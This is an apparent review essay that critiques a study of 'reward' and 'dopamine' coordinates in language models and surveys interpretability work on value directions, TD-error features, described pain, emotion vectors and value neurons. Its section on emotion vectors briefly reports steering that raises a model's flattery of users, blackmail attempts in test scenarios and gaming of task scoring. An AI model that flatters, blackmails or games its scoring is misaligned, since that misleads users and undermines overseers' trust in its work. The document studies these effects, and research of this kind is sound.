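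Taken literally, this loss can favour the wrong values. Suppose a model's first step is right half the time and settles whether the answer will be correct. The true state value is 0.5 at the start, then 1 after a right step or 0 after a wrong one. These values give TD errors of size 0.5 and 0, and a loss of 0.25. If a probe's value instead moves only to 0.75 or 0.25 after the first step, both errors have size 0.25 and the loss is 0.125, so training would favour these wrong values. TD learning usually avoids this by treating the next state's value as a fixed target in each update. Without this, the probe would still be right about the starting state in this example, but it would spread sudden changes in value over several steps. That would matter for the dopamine coordinates, which are supposed to respond to such changes.

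### Pruning the probe

To find the coordinates that the probe relies on, Xu and colleagues added up the sizes of the weights that connect each input to the hidden units:

scoreᵢ = |W₁,ᵢ| + |W₂,ᵢ| + … + |W₁₀₂₄,ᵢ|

They removed the probe's inputs with the lowest scores, left the other weights unchanged, and tested the reduced probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random problem the model goes on to solve than to a random problem it gets wrong.

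AUC stayed roughly level as more inputs were removed, and sometimes rose slightly. This held for maths and science questions, for several model families, and for layers throughout the network. The revision adds coding and instruction-following tasks. The paper describes the fraction as less than 1%, but the highest pruning level listed in its settings is 99%, so the smallest set tested was 1% of the coordinates.

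The score ignores how much each activation varies, which affects the prediction as much as the weight does. Suppose coordinate A varies by about 10 between states and has a weight of 0.1, while coordinate B varies by 0.1 and has a weight of 1. A changes the hidden unit's input by about 1 and B by 0.1, yet B gets the higher score. Unless the inputs are on a common scale, the top 1% by weight may not be the 1% that most affect the prediction.

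The test sets can also be small. The researchers held out 20% of MATH500's 500 problems. With 100 problems and a model that solves about three-quarters of them, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods could easily be chance. The level curves are still informative because every point on a curve uses the same problems. The revision shows the uncertainty by resampling the held-out problems.

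### What a small sufficient set leaves open

Even if 36 coordinates are enough for the probe, the other 3,548 may contain the same information. Suppose the model forms an imperfect estimate of its chances, good enough for an AUC of 0.70, and every coordinate contains this estimate plus its own random noise of equal size. A probe on one coordinate would get an AUC of about 0.64. Averaging any 36 coordinates would remove nearly all the added noise and give 0.698, while averaging all 3,584 would give 0.700. The pruning curve would be almost flat, as Xu and colleagues found, even though the signal in this example is spread evenly over the whole stream.

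The example is deliberately extreme, but two experiments could show how close real models are to it. One would train a new probe on 36 random coordinates, and the other would train one on all coordinates except the value coordinates. If both probes did much worse than the original, the signal would be concentrated in the value coordinates. Neither version of the paper includes a random-coordinate baseline for the pruning curves. One would be useful because Cavus and colleagues, in work on hallucination neurons, found that separate small sets of neurons could carry much the same signal.

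The probe may also be detecting something simpler than an assessment of the model's chances. Long questions are often harder, and on one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, question length alone predicts success with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the value probe. Even if that gap is noise, question length is a plausible alternative explanation for the probe's performance on that model. A probe could do well by picking up length, topic or vocabulary. Its output would still estimate state value, but that would not show that the model had assessed whether it could solve the problem.

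Much of the evidence comes from layers 2 to 4, which makes this explanation more plausible. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, and it has done very little computation on the question by layer 2. Surface properties of the question are easy to recover that early, while judging whether a proof will succeed should take more computation. Useful comparisons would be a probe given only the words of the question and a probe on a network with random weights.

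However, question length cannot fully explain the performance of value probes. Xu and colleagues trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH500 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Even without retraining, it reached an AUC of 0.692, slightly ahead of question length at 0.661.

In another test, the researchers read the probe at the last token of the finished response. AUC was mostly above 0.8 for all four models on Minerva Math, a set of harder science and maths questions. The authors say this is to be expected, since the model's whole solution is then available. But the end of a response also contains new clues, such as the solution's length or whether the model reached an answer, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that the signal found before the answer has become stronger.

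### Overlap between datasets and models

A real reward subsystem should be in the same place whatever the task. Xu and colleagues tested this with intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of coordinates that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two lists of 36 coordinates share 16, the IoU is 16/56, or 0.29. Two random lists of that length would have an average IoU of 0.005.

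Some of the overlaps were large. In layer 3 of the 14-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of coordinates for GSM8K and the top 1% for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had an IoU above 0.6. Each list has about 51 coordinates, so they must have shared about 39. The revision also compares Qwen2.5-7B with two models trained from it with different reinforcement-learning procedures. At 99% pruning, the value coordinates of Qwen2.5-7B had IoUs of 0.283 and 0.290 with those of the two later models, and the later models had an IoU of 0.236 with each other.

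These numbers are far above 0.005, but random lists are a very weak baseline. If some coordinates have unusual activations on every text, probes trained on different targets might all give them unusual weights. A better baseline would be the overlap between two probes trained on shuffled rewards. This would also account for any agreement caused by shared starting weights. The settings list a single random seed, and if two probes start from identical random weights, their final rankings may stay related for reasons unrelated to the model.

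A stable location is also weak evidence of a function. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on maths. To look for features specific to one of the models, they used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once. The features reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from another random start, but ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of random controls matched for magnitude.

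The overlap with the original Qwen2.5-7B also makes it unclear whether "reward" is the right word. Xu and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that value-related representations exist before reinforcement learning. This is possible, since predicting whether a passage of reasoning is going well could help a model predict text. But the coordinates may instead have some general role in the model and happen to be useful for predicting rewards.

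### Zeroing the coordinates

Xu and colleagues ablated the top 1% of coordinates in one layer of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by setting them to zero, then tested the model on MATH500, where the intact model's accuracy is 75.2%. The February version of the paper also gives results for coordinates chosen with a probe trained only on the final reward.

| Layer | Value coordinates (TD-trained probe) | Value coordinates (final-reward probe) | Random coordinates |
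|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 66.4% | 74.6% |

Zeroing the coordinates from the TD-trained probe lowers the model's score by 54.9 points on average, while zeroing those from the final-reward probe (middle column) lowers it by only 8.8. The reason for this difference is unclear, because both probes learned to predict the same reward and the researchers ranked their inputs in the same way. Xu and colleagues conclude that TD training finds coordinates more critical to reasoning. That may be right, particularly if the final-reward probe was worse at its task. But if it predicted success about as well, then information about expected reward would not explain why zeroing the TD-trained probe's coordinates does so much more damage. Comparing the two probes' AUCs would help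 to decide this.

The random coordinates are a weak control because they are not matched to the value coordinates in size or variance. To address this kind of concern, the revision zeroes several other unusual parts of layer 2, including massive activations, super weights, "rogue dimensions" (coordinates with outsized activations that dominate comparisons between vectors), and attention sinks (tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention).

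| Zeroed in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Attention sinks | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Value coordinates | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

Ablating the value coordinates does by far the most damage, but the massive-activation control has a serious timing problem, because these activations appear suddenly at a layer that differs from model to model. Sun and colleagues found that they first appear at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's activations look ordinary until layer 7 and are enormous from then on. For Qwen2.5-7B itself, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the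 Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers.

The massive activations almost certainly did not exist yet at layer 2. Zeroing the coordinates where they later appear removes only ordinary values, and the MLPs can still create the massive activations afterwards, so it is unsurprising that accuracy barely changed.

The control would be much more informative at layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2%, because the massive activations should be present by then. Zeroing them is known to wreck other models, and a random 1% of coordinates would usually miss them. If two coordinates held them, a random selection would include at least one only 2% of the time. Checking whether the layer-5 value coordinates include the ones with massive activations would be a good start. If they do, mean ablation could show whether zeroing removed information or just a constant.

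Massive activations that don't exist yet cannot directly explain the drop at layer 2, but there may be an indirect route. In Llama 2 7B, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the MLP that creates them adds roughly

λ(s·x)²

to each affected coordinate, where x is the normalised stream, s is a fixed direction and λ is large. Because of the square, halving s·x at the first token would cut the massive activation to a quarter of its usual size. Zeroing 36 coordinates at layer 2 might weaken s·x enough to disrupt everything that later depends on the massive activations. Nothing in the published results shows that this happens in Qwen2.5-7B, but researchers could check by measuring the massive activations after the ablation.

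Another control in the revision uses a probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. It addresses the objection that zeroing the coordinates any probe relies on would do similar harm. Even if zeroing one probe's coordinates did much more harm than zeroing the other's, the reason would be unclear, because the two sets may also differ in the size of their activations or in how much later layers depend on them. The comparison would be stronger if both ablations changed the residual stream by the same amount or raised the loss on ordinary text equally.

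### One dissociation or two

If value coordinates were important specifically for reasoning, zeroing them should do little harm to simple recall. The revision reports this pattern at layer 2, where the ablation lowers accuracy by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K and 16.0 on ARC. Accuracy rises by 3.6 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions that usually need only a few words in reply.

Psychologists call this pattern, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, a single dissociation. It can arise because the damaged part serves only the impaired ability, or because both abilities depend on that part and one is more easily disrupted. For example, a patient with a mild brain injury may fail at long division but still name animals, without having lost a region devoted to division.

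A double dissociation adds a second kind of damage with the opposite effect.

| | Maths problems | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the value coordinates | Much worse | About the same |
| Zero another set of coordinates | About the same | Much worse |

The result in the second row would be hard to explain if maths were merely the more fragile task. For the value coordinates, Xu and colleagues do not identify a counterpart set whose removal damages recall and spares maths.

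Other researchers have found double dissociations in language models. Kong and colleagues found that ablating neurons with unusually distributed inputs harmed grammar more than a control ablation that raised perplexity equally, but did less harm on a range of tasks unrelated to grammar. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answered a question about a rubber band aged by heat. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its "language neurons" were ablated, and it wrote grammatical sentences that reached the wrong physical conclusions when its "physical reasoning neurons" were ablated. This example shows the pattern clearly, but it is much weaker evidence than Kong and colleagues' benchmarks because it includes only one answer per condition.

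The single dissociation could arise because the answers differ in length, even if the value coordinates have no reward-specific role. If the ablation gave every token an extra 0.2% chance of an error that makes the answer wrong, 55% of 300-token solutions would avoid such an error, compared with 99% of 5-token answers. No published experiment has tested this hypothesis on the value coordinates.

This very simple model fits the results surprisingly well. After the layer-2 ablation, the language model keeps 49% of its original accuracy on MATH500, 57% on GSM8K and 81% on ARC. With a slip rate of 0.2%, these figures would require answers of about 354, 283 and 108 tokens. Those lengths are plausible for worked solutions to hard maths problems, easier maths problems and multiple-choice science questions. The same reasoning could also explain the layer-5 result. A slip rate of about 1.2% would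 reduce accuracy on 354-token answers to the observed 1.6% of its original level, but 94% of 5-token answers would survive.

The fit is not strong evidence, because Xu and colleagues do not report how long the answers were and the 0.2% rate was chosen for convenience. Some damaged answers on ARC would also be right by luck. The small gain on PopQA doesn't follow from the hypothesis, but small gains can occur by chance. Zeroing random coordinates at layer 2 also raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.8 points.

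Several experiments could separate the effect of answer length from that of reasoning. Researchers could ask the ablated model for long answers that need little reasoning, such as an exact copy of a 300-token passage, and for one-word answers to simple sums. If the slips were general, the model would copy poorly but still get most short sums right. Researchers could also have the ablated model read the intact model's correct solutions and measure its loss at each token. If the coordinates mattered for reasoning in particular, the loss should rise mainly at the steps where the solution makes progress. The listed settings also sample from the model's probabilities, which sometimes picks unlikely tokens, so always choosing the most likely token might prevent many of the slips.

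### The "dopamine" coordinates

A dopamine coordinate is supposed to track the TD error: it should rise when the model's chances suddenly improve and fall when they worsen. In the February version, Xu and colleagues looked for such coordinates among the responses that the value probe had judged most wrongly. "Positive surprises" were problems with a low predicted value that the model solved, and "negative surprises" had a high predicted value but ended in failure. After normalising and smoothing each coordinate's activations over the response, they computed

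score = (median peak in positive surprises) − (median trough in negative surprises)

They kept the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer.

This score can select coordinates that have nothing to do with surprise, because it doesn't compare the peaks in successful responses with those in failed ones. Suppose coordinate A swings between +2 and −2 in every response, whatever the outcome. Its score is 2 − (−2) = 4. Coordinate B rises to +1 only when the model unexpectedly succeeds and falls to −1 only when it unexpectedly fails, as a dopamine coordinate should. Its score is 2, so A ranks higher. Xu and colleagues also required the median peak to be above zero and the median trough below zero, but nearly any coordinate will pass that test once its average is subtracted.

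The main example is coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model. In one response it spikes around the 300th token, where the model derives a key conclusion, and again near the end, where the model computes the final answer. In another it dips between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the model makes a mistake. The coordinate was also among the top 50 on another set of maths problems. These examples are suggestive, but a coordinate that responds to statements of results would also peak at intermediate conclusions and final answers. A TD error should be close to zero when the model reaches an answer it was already almost certain to get right, so such cases would be a good way to tell the two apart.

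The February version also reports that zeroing value coordinates in earlier layers changed the shape of coordinate 1517's curve, while zeroing random ones hardly did. The researchers took this as a sign that the two kinds of coordinate work together. But they zeroed 20% of the coordinates, twenty times the share that crippled the 7-billion-parameter model. Damage on that scale probably alters most later activations. The result would show a special connection only if the curves of other coordinates in layer 5 changed less.

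The revision replaces the score with a second probe, which predicts each paragraph's TD error from the activations averaged over its tokens. This is an improvement because it gives a number that can be compared across models and methods. Xu and colleagues measured Spearman correlation, which compares how two lists rank the same items and ranges from −1 to 1. They considered only paragraphs with a TD error above a threshold and tried four thresholds. The best, 0.3, gave an average correlation of 0.281 over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, while the others gave between 0.152 and 0.267. The activations therefore contain some information about which steps help or hurt, but a correlation of 0.281 means the probe accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. Individual layers may do better or worse than this average.

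The "dopamine" neurons in language models are only loosely comparable to those in the brain. Biologists can identify dopamine neurons by their chemistry and their place in the brain, whereas a dopamine coordinate in a language model is whatever a researcher's score or probe selects. In the brain, the dopamine signal is thought to drive learning by changing the connections between neurons. A language model's weights stay fixed while it writes an answer, so a coordinate that tracked the TD error could not change them during that time. During reinforcement learning, the training software normally computes the learning signal outside the network. Dopamine's role in the brain is also not fully settled, since studies in rats and humans suggest that it conveys more than errors in predicted value.

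The revision accepts much of this. Xu and colleagues now say that the terms are analogies for what the coordinates predict and do not establish a biological correspondence. The idea that language models contain TD-like signals doesn't depend on these coordinates. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had already reported such signals in the features of Llama 3 70B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

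### Practical uses

The probes can be useful even if no reward subsystem exists. Xu and colleagues compared several ways to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would solve a GSM8K problem. Their value probe, trained only on MATH500, had the highest AUC.

| Method | AUC on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Value probe | 0.692 |
| Length of the question | 0.661 |
| Probe using one direction in the full residual stream | 0.641 |
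| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.640 |
| Probability of the first token of the answer | 0.570 |

The probe predicts success better than the model's stated confidence does, which suggests that the activations contain information about success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The probe needs only a handful of coordinates at the end of the prompt. Its AUC of 0.692 is still modest. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it won't, the probe ranks them in the wrong order about three times in ten.

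The dopamine probe did well as a guide to search. When the researchers used it to score reasoning steps and choose between them, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 90.7% with ordinary decoding to 94.4%, cutting errors by about 40%. An existing method for scoring steps reached 92.8%, and choosing at random gave no improvement. The probe had again been trained on MATH500, so it was not relying on details of the GSM8K problems.

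These results are good evidence that the activations contain usable information about success and progress, but they don't show where the model stores that information or whether it uses it. A probe could be just as useful if it read question difficulty from traces scattered across the residual stream. Xu and colleagues also warn that the probes may need retraining when the model changes substantially, because the state value depends on how well that model performs.

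### The replication and the word "causal"

In the revision's list of limitations, Xu and colleagues say their interventions offer "preliminary insights". They thank Nell Watson for an independent pre-registered replication (its methods and predictions were fixed in advance) and say it improved their understanding of the results. They leave to future work the probe's stability across rollouts and large activation magnitudes, both possible confounds.

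The training data had only one rollout, or sampled answer, per problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, that problem's label is effectively random. Generating new answers would change many such labels and could change which coordinates rank highest. The researchers could measure this effect by repeating the whole procedure on new answers to the same problems. Sampling several answers per problem would also make the labels more accurate.

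The massive-activation control was meant to address the second confound, but size-matched controls in every layer would test it much better than a single comparison at layer 2.

The revision's abstract still contains the phrase "causal evidence". This is justified in a narrow sense, because zeroing the coordinates does cause accuracy to fall. But to support the claim of a reward subsystem, the evidence must show that the coordinates matter because they carry an estimate of the reward. Zeroing cannot show that, because it also removes everything else the coordinates carry.

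Steering would be a more direct test, and Xu and colleagues propose it as a next step. Researchers could shift the value coordinates slightly within their normal range, for example enough to raise the probe's prediction from 0.4 to 0.6, and observe the model's behaviour. If the model uses the signal as an estimate of success, raising it might make the model more confident in its current approach, and lowering it might make the model check its work or try another method. If the text stayed the same apart from scattered errors, that would suggest that the probe can decode an estimate of success that the model does not use.

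## Other searches for reward, emotion and human values inside models

Xu and colleagues left the steering of their value coordinates for later work. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar steering test on a direction in Qwen3-8B. The model's confidence rose and fell as expected if the direction encodes an estimate of success. Other groups have looked for representations of TD errors, emotions, human values and pain described in text. Most of them studied directions or features, so even their best results suggest that a signal exists without showing that it sits in a few coordinates.

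### Directions for how well things are going

Jiang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash. It gets +1 or −1 after each attempt and eventually works out the criterion. For the first new paragraph after that, the researchers computed

v = (mean activation after the criterion is met) − (mean activation before it is met)

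In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the words after the dash count as high value and the words before it as low value.

The researchers then steered layer 21 with v while the model worked on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Adding v made the model use backtracking phrases such as "Wait" less often and say more often that its answer would be correct. Subtracting v did the opposite. When the model was asked whether its answer would be *incorrect*, adding v made it say "yes" less often, so v does more than promote the word "yes".

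It is less clear that v measures the chance of success. It separated the two kinds of token with an AUC above 0.95 on criteria it was not built from, but the high-value words always come later in the paragraph, so a direction for "late in the paragraph" might separate them equally well. The AIME results are hard to explain that way, but they concern the model's stated confidence, which can differ from its real chances. The results on code are more worrying, although readings along v were usually lower for corrupted programs than for correct ones. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations when the researchers shuffled the lines, 0.69 when they renamed the variables to single letters, and smaller for actual bugs. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so v may partly measure how orderly or familiar the code looks.

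Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, started from real training rewards. At New York University, they trained language models by reinforcement learning to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. One emoji, "Gold", gave a reward of 20, another, "Mold", gave −10, and each ordinary step cost 0.1. Let G, M and P be the average activations for moves that led to Gold, Mold and ordinary path tiles. The two vectors are

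v_Gold = G − (M + P)/2 and v_Mold = M − (G + P)/2

The Mold vector promoted tokens about failure and impossibility and aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty. The Gold vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also had these effects on models that had not been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training drew on an existing axis of "functional welfare", an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

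The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, but the subtraction produces some of this by itself. If the three averages had nothing in common, with G = (1, 0, 0), M = (0, 1, 0) and P = (0, 0, 1), then v_Gold would be (1, −0.5, −0.5) and v_Mold would be (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, would be −0.5. *functional-wellbeing*, an outside replication by davidafrica, reports −0.54 for Qwen3-4B, hardly beyond that baseline, and −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, close to the original result. Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, had +0.09. The New York researchers also compared Gold and Mold with the path tiles alone. Three unrelated averages would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions, which is much better evidence for a shared axis.

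Most of the effects persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples instead of reward scores, so the axis doesn't seem specific to reward. It may be a general direction for success and failure, or for good and bad. It also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions even when the model was about equally confident in both, so it doesn't only represent confidence.

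### TD errors in a simple game

The features Demircan and colleagues found in Llama 3 70B concern rewards that appear in the prompt. In their first game, the model chooses Left or Right to reach an "apple" or "orange" state, which earns no points, and then chooses again to win points. It plays 30 rounds, and the earlier rounds stay in the prompt.

The first step of this game distinguishes a TD error from a simple reaction to points. If a player values the start at 3 points and the orange state at 5, reaching the orange state earns no points but gives a TD error, without discounting, of 0 + 5 − 3 = +2. A player that learns only from immediate points would expect none at this step and get none, so its error would be 0. Llama's choices fitted a TD learner better than one that learns only from immediate points.

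The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations during the game and compared every feature with the TD errors of a simulated learner. The best match, in block 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of an agent learning to cross a grid. Zeroing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 clearly reduced its accuracy, while zeroing four control features had little effect.

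The control features had the lowest correlation with TD errors. Some may rarely be active, so features matched for activity would be a better control. Demircan and colleagues also studied only one model, and their autoencoders were specific to each task, so the features may not play a similar role in ordinary text.

The third task had no rewards. Llama saw a random walk through a network of words and predicted the next word. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the TD errors of a learner that predicts which words will come up later, whereas the best correlation with simple surprise at the next word was 0.18. Zeroing the TD feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Even a perfect predictor would get only about 25%, because there were about four equally likely next words at each step. TD errors can therefore help a model learn sequences that involve no rewards, so finding them does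 not show that the model has a system for reward. These features also do not confirm the "dopamine" coordinates of Xu and colleagues, which are meant to track changes in the model's own chance of answering correctly.

### Choices about described pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether descriptions of pain and pleasure can motivate a model's choices. Models played a game for points in which they were told that one choice would bring pain or pleasure. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, gave up points in at least one version of the game once the described intensity passed a threshold.

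*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) examined the activations of Gemma-2-9B-it during a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 will cause pain, and others that choosing 2 will bring pleasure. The intensity is either a number from 1 to 10 or a phrase such as "very mild".

| Prompt | Model chose 2 | Model chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
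| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| Pain for choosing 3, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain for choosing 3, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure for choosing 2, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

This model made almost no trade-offs. It avoided even "extremely mild" pain, and pleasure changed its choice only when the intensity was given as a number. Probes could recover much of the pain's intensity from the activations, which is unsurprising because the prompt states it, but the model's choice barely depended on that intensity.

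A probe also separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly in the first layers, but this means little because Bianco and Shiller tested each probe on the prompts they had fitted it to. They used 36 prompts (ten numbers and eight phrases each for pain and pleasure), while the residual stream has 3,584 coordinates. With so many more coordinates than prompts, a linear probe can usually reproduce even random labels.

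The researchers compared the probes with a classifier that used only word counts. Its AUC was 0.259, or 0.741 with its ranking reversed. But every pain prompt contains "pain" where the matching pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so word counts should separate them perfectly. The low score suggests a problem with the baseline and is not evidence that the activations contain more information than the words do.

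The interventions are more informative. Before steering, the model's score for "2" was 1.25 points higher than its score for "3", which gives "2" a 78% chance if those are the only options. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure, scaled the resulting direction to length 1, and added or subtracted up to 200 units of it at layer 15. Adding 200 units raised the chance of "2" to 90%, and subtracting 200 lowered it to 42%. Changes of one or two units had almost no effect. At layer 13, adding the pleasure direction made "2" less likely. A random direction of the same length would have been a useful control, since such a large addition may shift the scores whatever it represents.

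Removing the direction altogether lowered the margin only from 1.25 to 1.125. Replacing the whole activation at the last token with the average for pain or pleasure changed nothing, and no single attention head had a large effect. Bianco and Shiller think the signal is distributed and partly redundant. Alternatively, they may have intervened too early, because the model has 42 layers and those after layer 15 can still use attention to read the word "pain" at its original position.

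### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

At Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories about each emotion, and the researchers computed

emotion vector = (mean activation on stories about the emotion) − (mean activation over all emotions)

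They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. This reduces the risk that a vector reflects something like the style of the stories.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered with the vectors on the words describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would choose a steered activity over one that previously had the same score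 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlations before steering predicted the effects of steering (r = 0.85), as one would expect if the model uses these vectors when it chooses.

But this doesn't require the model to be in an emotional state, because adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" may just make the activity look more pleasant, as inserting the adjective would. The added vectors were also large, at half the typical length of the residual stream in several layers. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also influence how often the model flatters users, attempts blackmail in test scenarios, or games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. They call all this "functional emotions" and say it does not imply subjective experience.

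The vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current passage, regardless of whose emotion it is. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increases the "terrified" reading in later layers, although the user isn't frightened. Readings at the start of the assistant's turn predict the emotional tone of its response (r = 0.87). The researchers found no evidence of a persistent activation representing the assistant's own mood, although the model can retrieve earlier readings through attention. A monitor that treated every high "desperate" reading as a sign of a desperate assistant would therefore raise false alarms whenever the text described a desperate person.

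*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to the term "functional emotions" for other reasons. In people, emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, but the evidence from Claude mostly concerns changes in output. It also argues that no human emotion has a uniform neural signature, so a model with a consistent vector for each emotion is less like a person.

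Part of the Anthropic result has been easy to reproduce. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Researchers who repeated the extraction in two open models found correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B. The axis was strong in Gemma's early layers and faded later, while in Apertus it appeared only in the middle layers. How well a second axis matched human ratings of emotional intensity depended on which model had written the stories.

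These replications don't test whether the vectors influence behaviour in open models. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that even simple word embeddings might show a similar arrangement of emotions, since "joy" and "delight" occur in similar texts. Repeating the preference experiment would be a stronger test.

### Emotions or words for emotions

A neuron that responds to texts about sadness may only be responding to words such as "devastated". According to *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), Lee and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that Llama models have "emotion neurons", whose distribution depends on the size of the model. They also warned that the neurons might respond to related words or sentence patterns.

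For *Whether, Not Which*, the clinical psychologist Keeman (2026) wrote 96 vignettes that convey eight emotions through events alone, without emotion words. In one about grief, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a small urn stands by a photograph. Keeman trained probes on six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes distinguished these vignettes from neutral ones with an AUC of about 1.00 in every model. For telling the eight emotions apart, the AUC fell from about 1.00 on ordinary emotional text to between 0.93 and 0.95 on the vignettes in the smallest models, and to about 0.98 or 0.99 in the others.

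These results show that the probes don't need explicit emotion words, but they could still be using simpler cues, such as the word "urn", which suggests grief. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a similar set of vignettes, excludes synonyms, related forms such as "furiously" and phrases such as "lost his temper", but it has to keep words that describe the situation. Keeman's baseline used fixed lists of emotional words. A harder baseline would be a classifier trained on the vignettes' own vocabulary and tested on new topics. The harder test matters because the probes detected emotional text almost perfectly within the first few layers, where the model has done little to combine the words into a situation. However, a probe gave 24 vivid but neutral stories an average probability of only 4% of being emotional, so it wasn't just detecting vivid writing.

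Keeman argues that models detect emotional importance separately from the particular emotion. The main causal evidence comes from copying activations between texts at the point where the model is about to name an emotion. The paper counts a copy as successful if it shifts the model's answer towards the source text's emotion, which happened in all 17 pairs of texts that expressed different emotions. Keeman concludes that the copy transferred a general signal of emotional importance. But if copying an activation from a text about rage makes the model more likely to answer "rage", the activation probably carries the particular emotion, or even the answer itself.

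Keeman also switched off whole layers. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, at least 12 of the 16 attention layers each lowered accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20 points when removed alone, but only one did so for texts with emotion words. In the 9-billion-parameter models, no single attention layer had that large an effect for either kind of text. Emotion words may therefore make a process look more local than it is. Keeman tested layers and probes but not the neurons that Lee and colleagues had selected, so a direct test would be to run the vignettes through those neurons.

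The best evidence for emotion neurons comes from models that take speech as input. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected neurons for each emotion in three models. Switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others, which general damage would not do. But some of these neurons may promote the answer "angry" without responding to anger in a voice. Having the model answer with arbitrary letters, and changing which letter stands for which emotion, could distinguish these neurons from ones that respond to the emotion itself.

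### Neurons for human values

The term "value neurons" may refer to neurons linked to human values or to neurons linked to expected reward. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz grouped human values into four broad orientations, including openness to change and self-enhancement. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) uses a method called ValueLocate to find neurons linked to each orientation. Fewer than 0.4% of neurons qualified. Editing them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B changed the models' scores on value questionnaires, while editing random neurons made no substantial difference.

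State value, V(s), depends on what is being rewarded. If human raters reward flattery, V(s) rises as the model begins a flattering but false answer, even though a neuron linked to honesty might indicate that the answer is dishonest. If the raters reward honesty instead, V(s) falls for the same text. So a neuron could track honesty perfectly and still not help predict reward unless we also knew what the raters rewarded.

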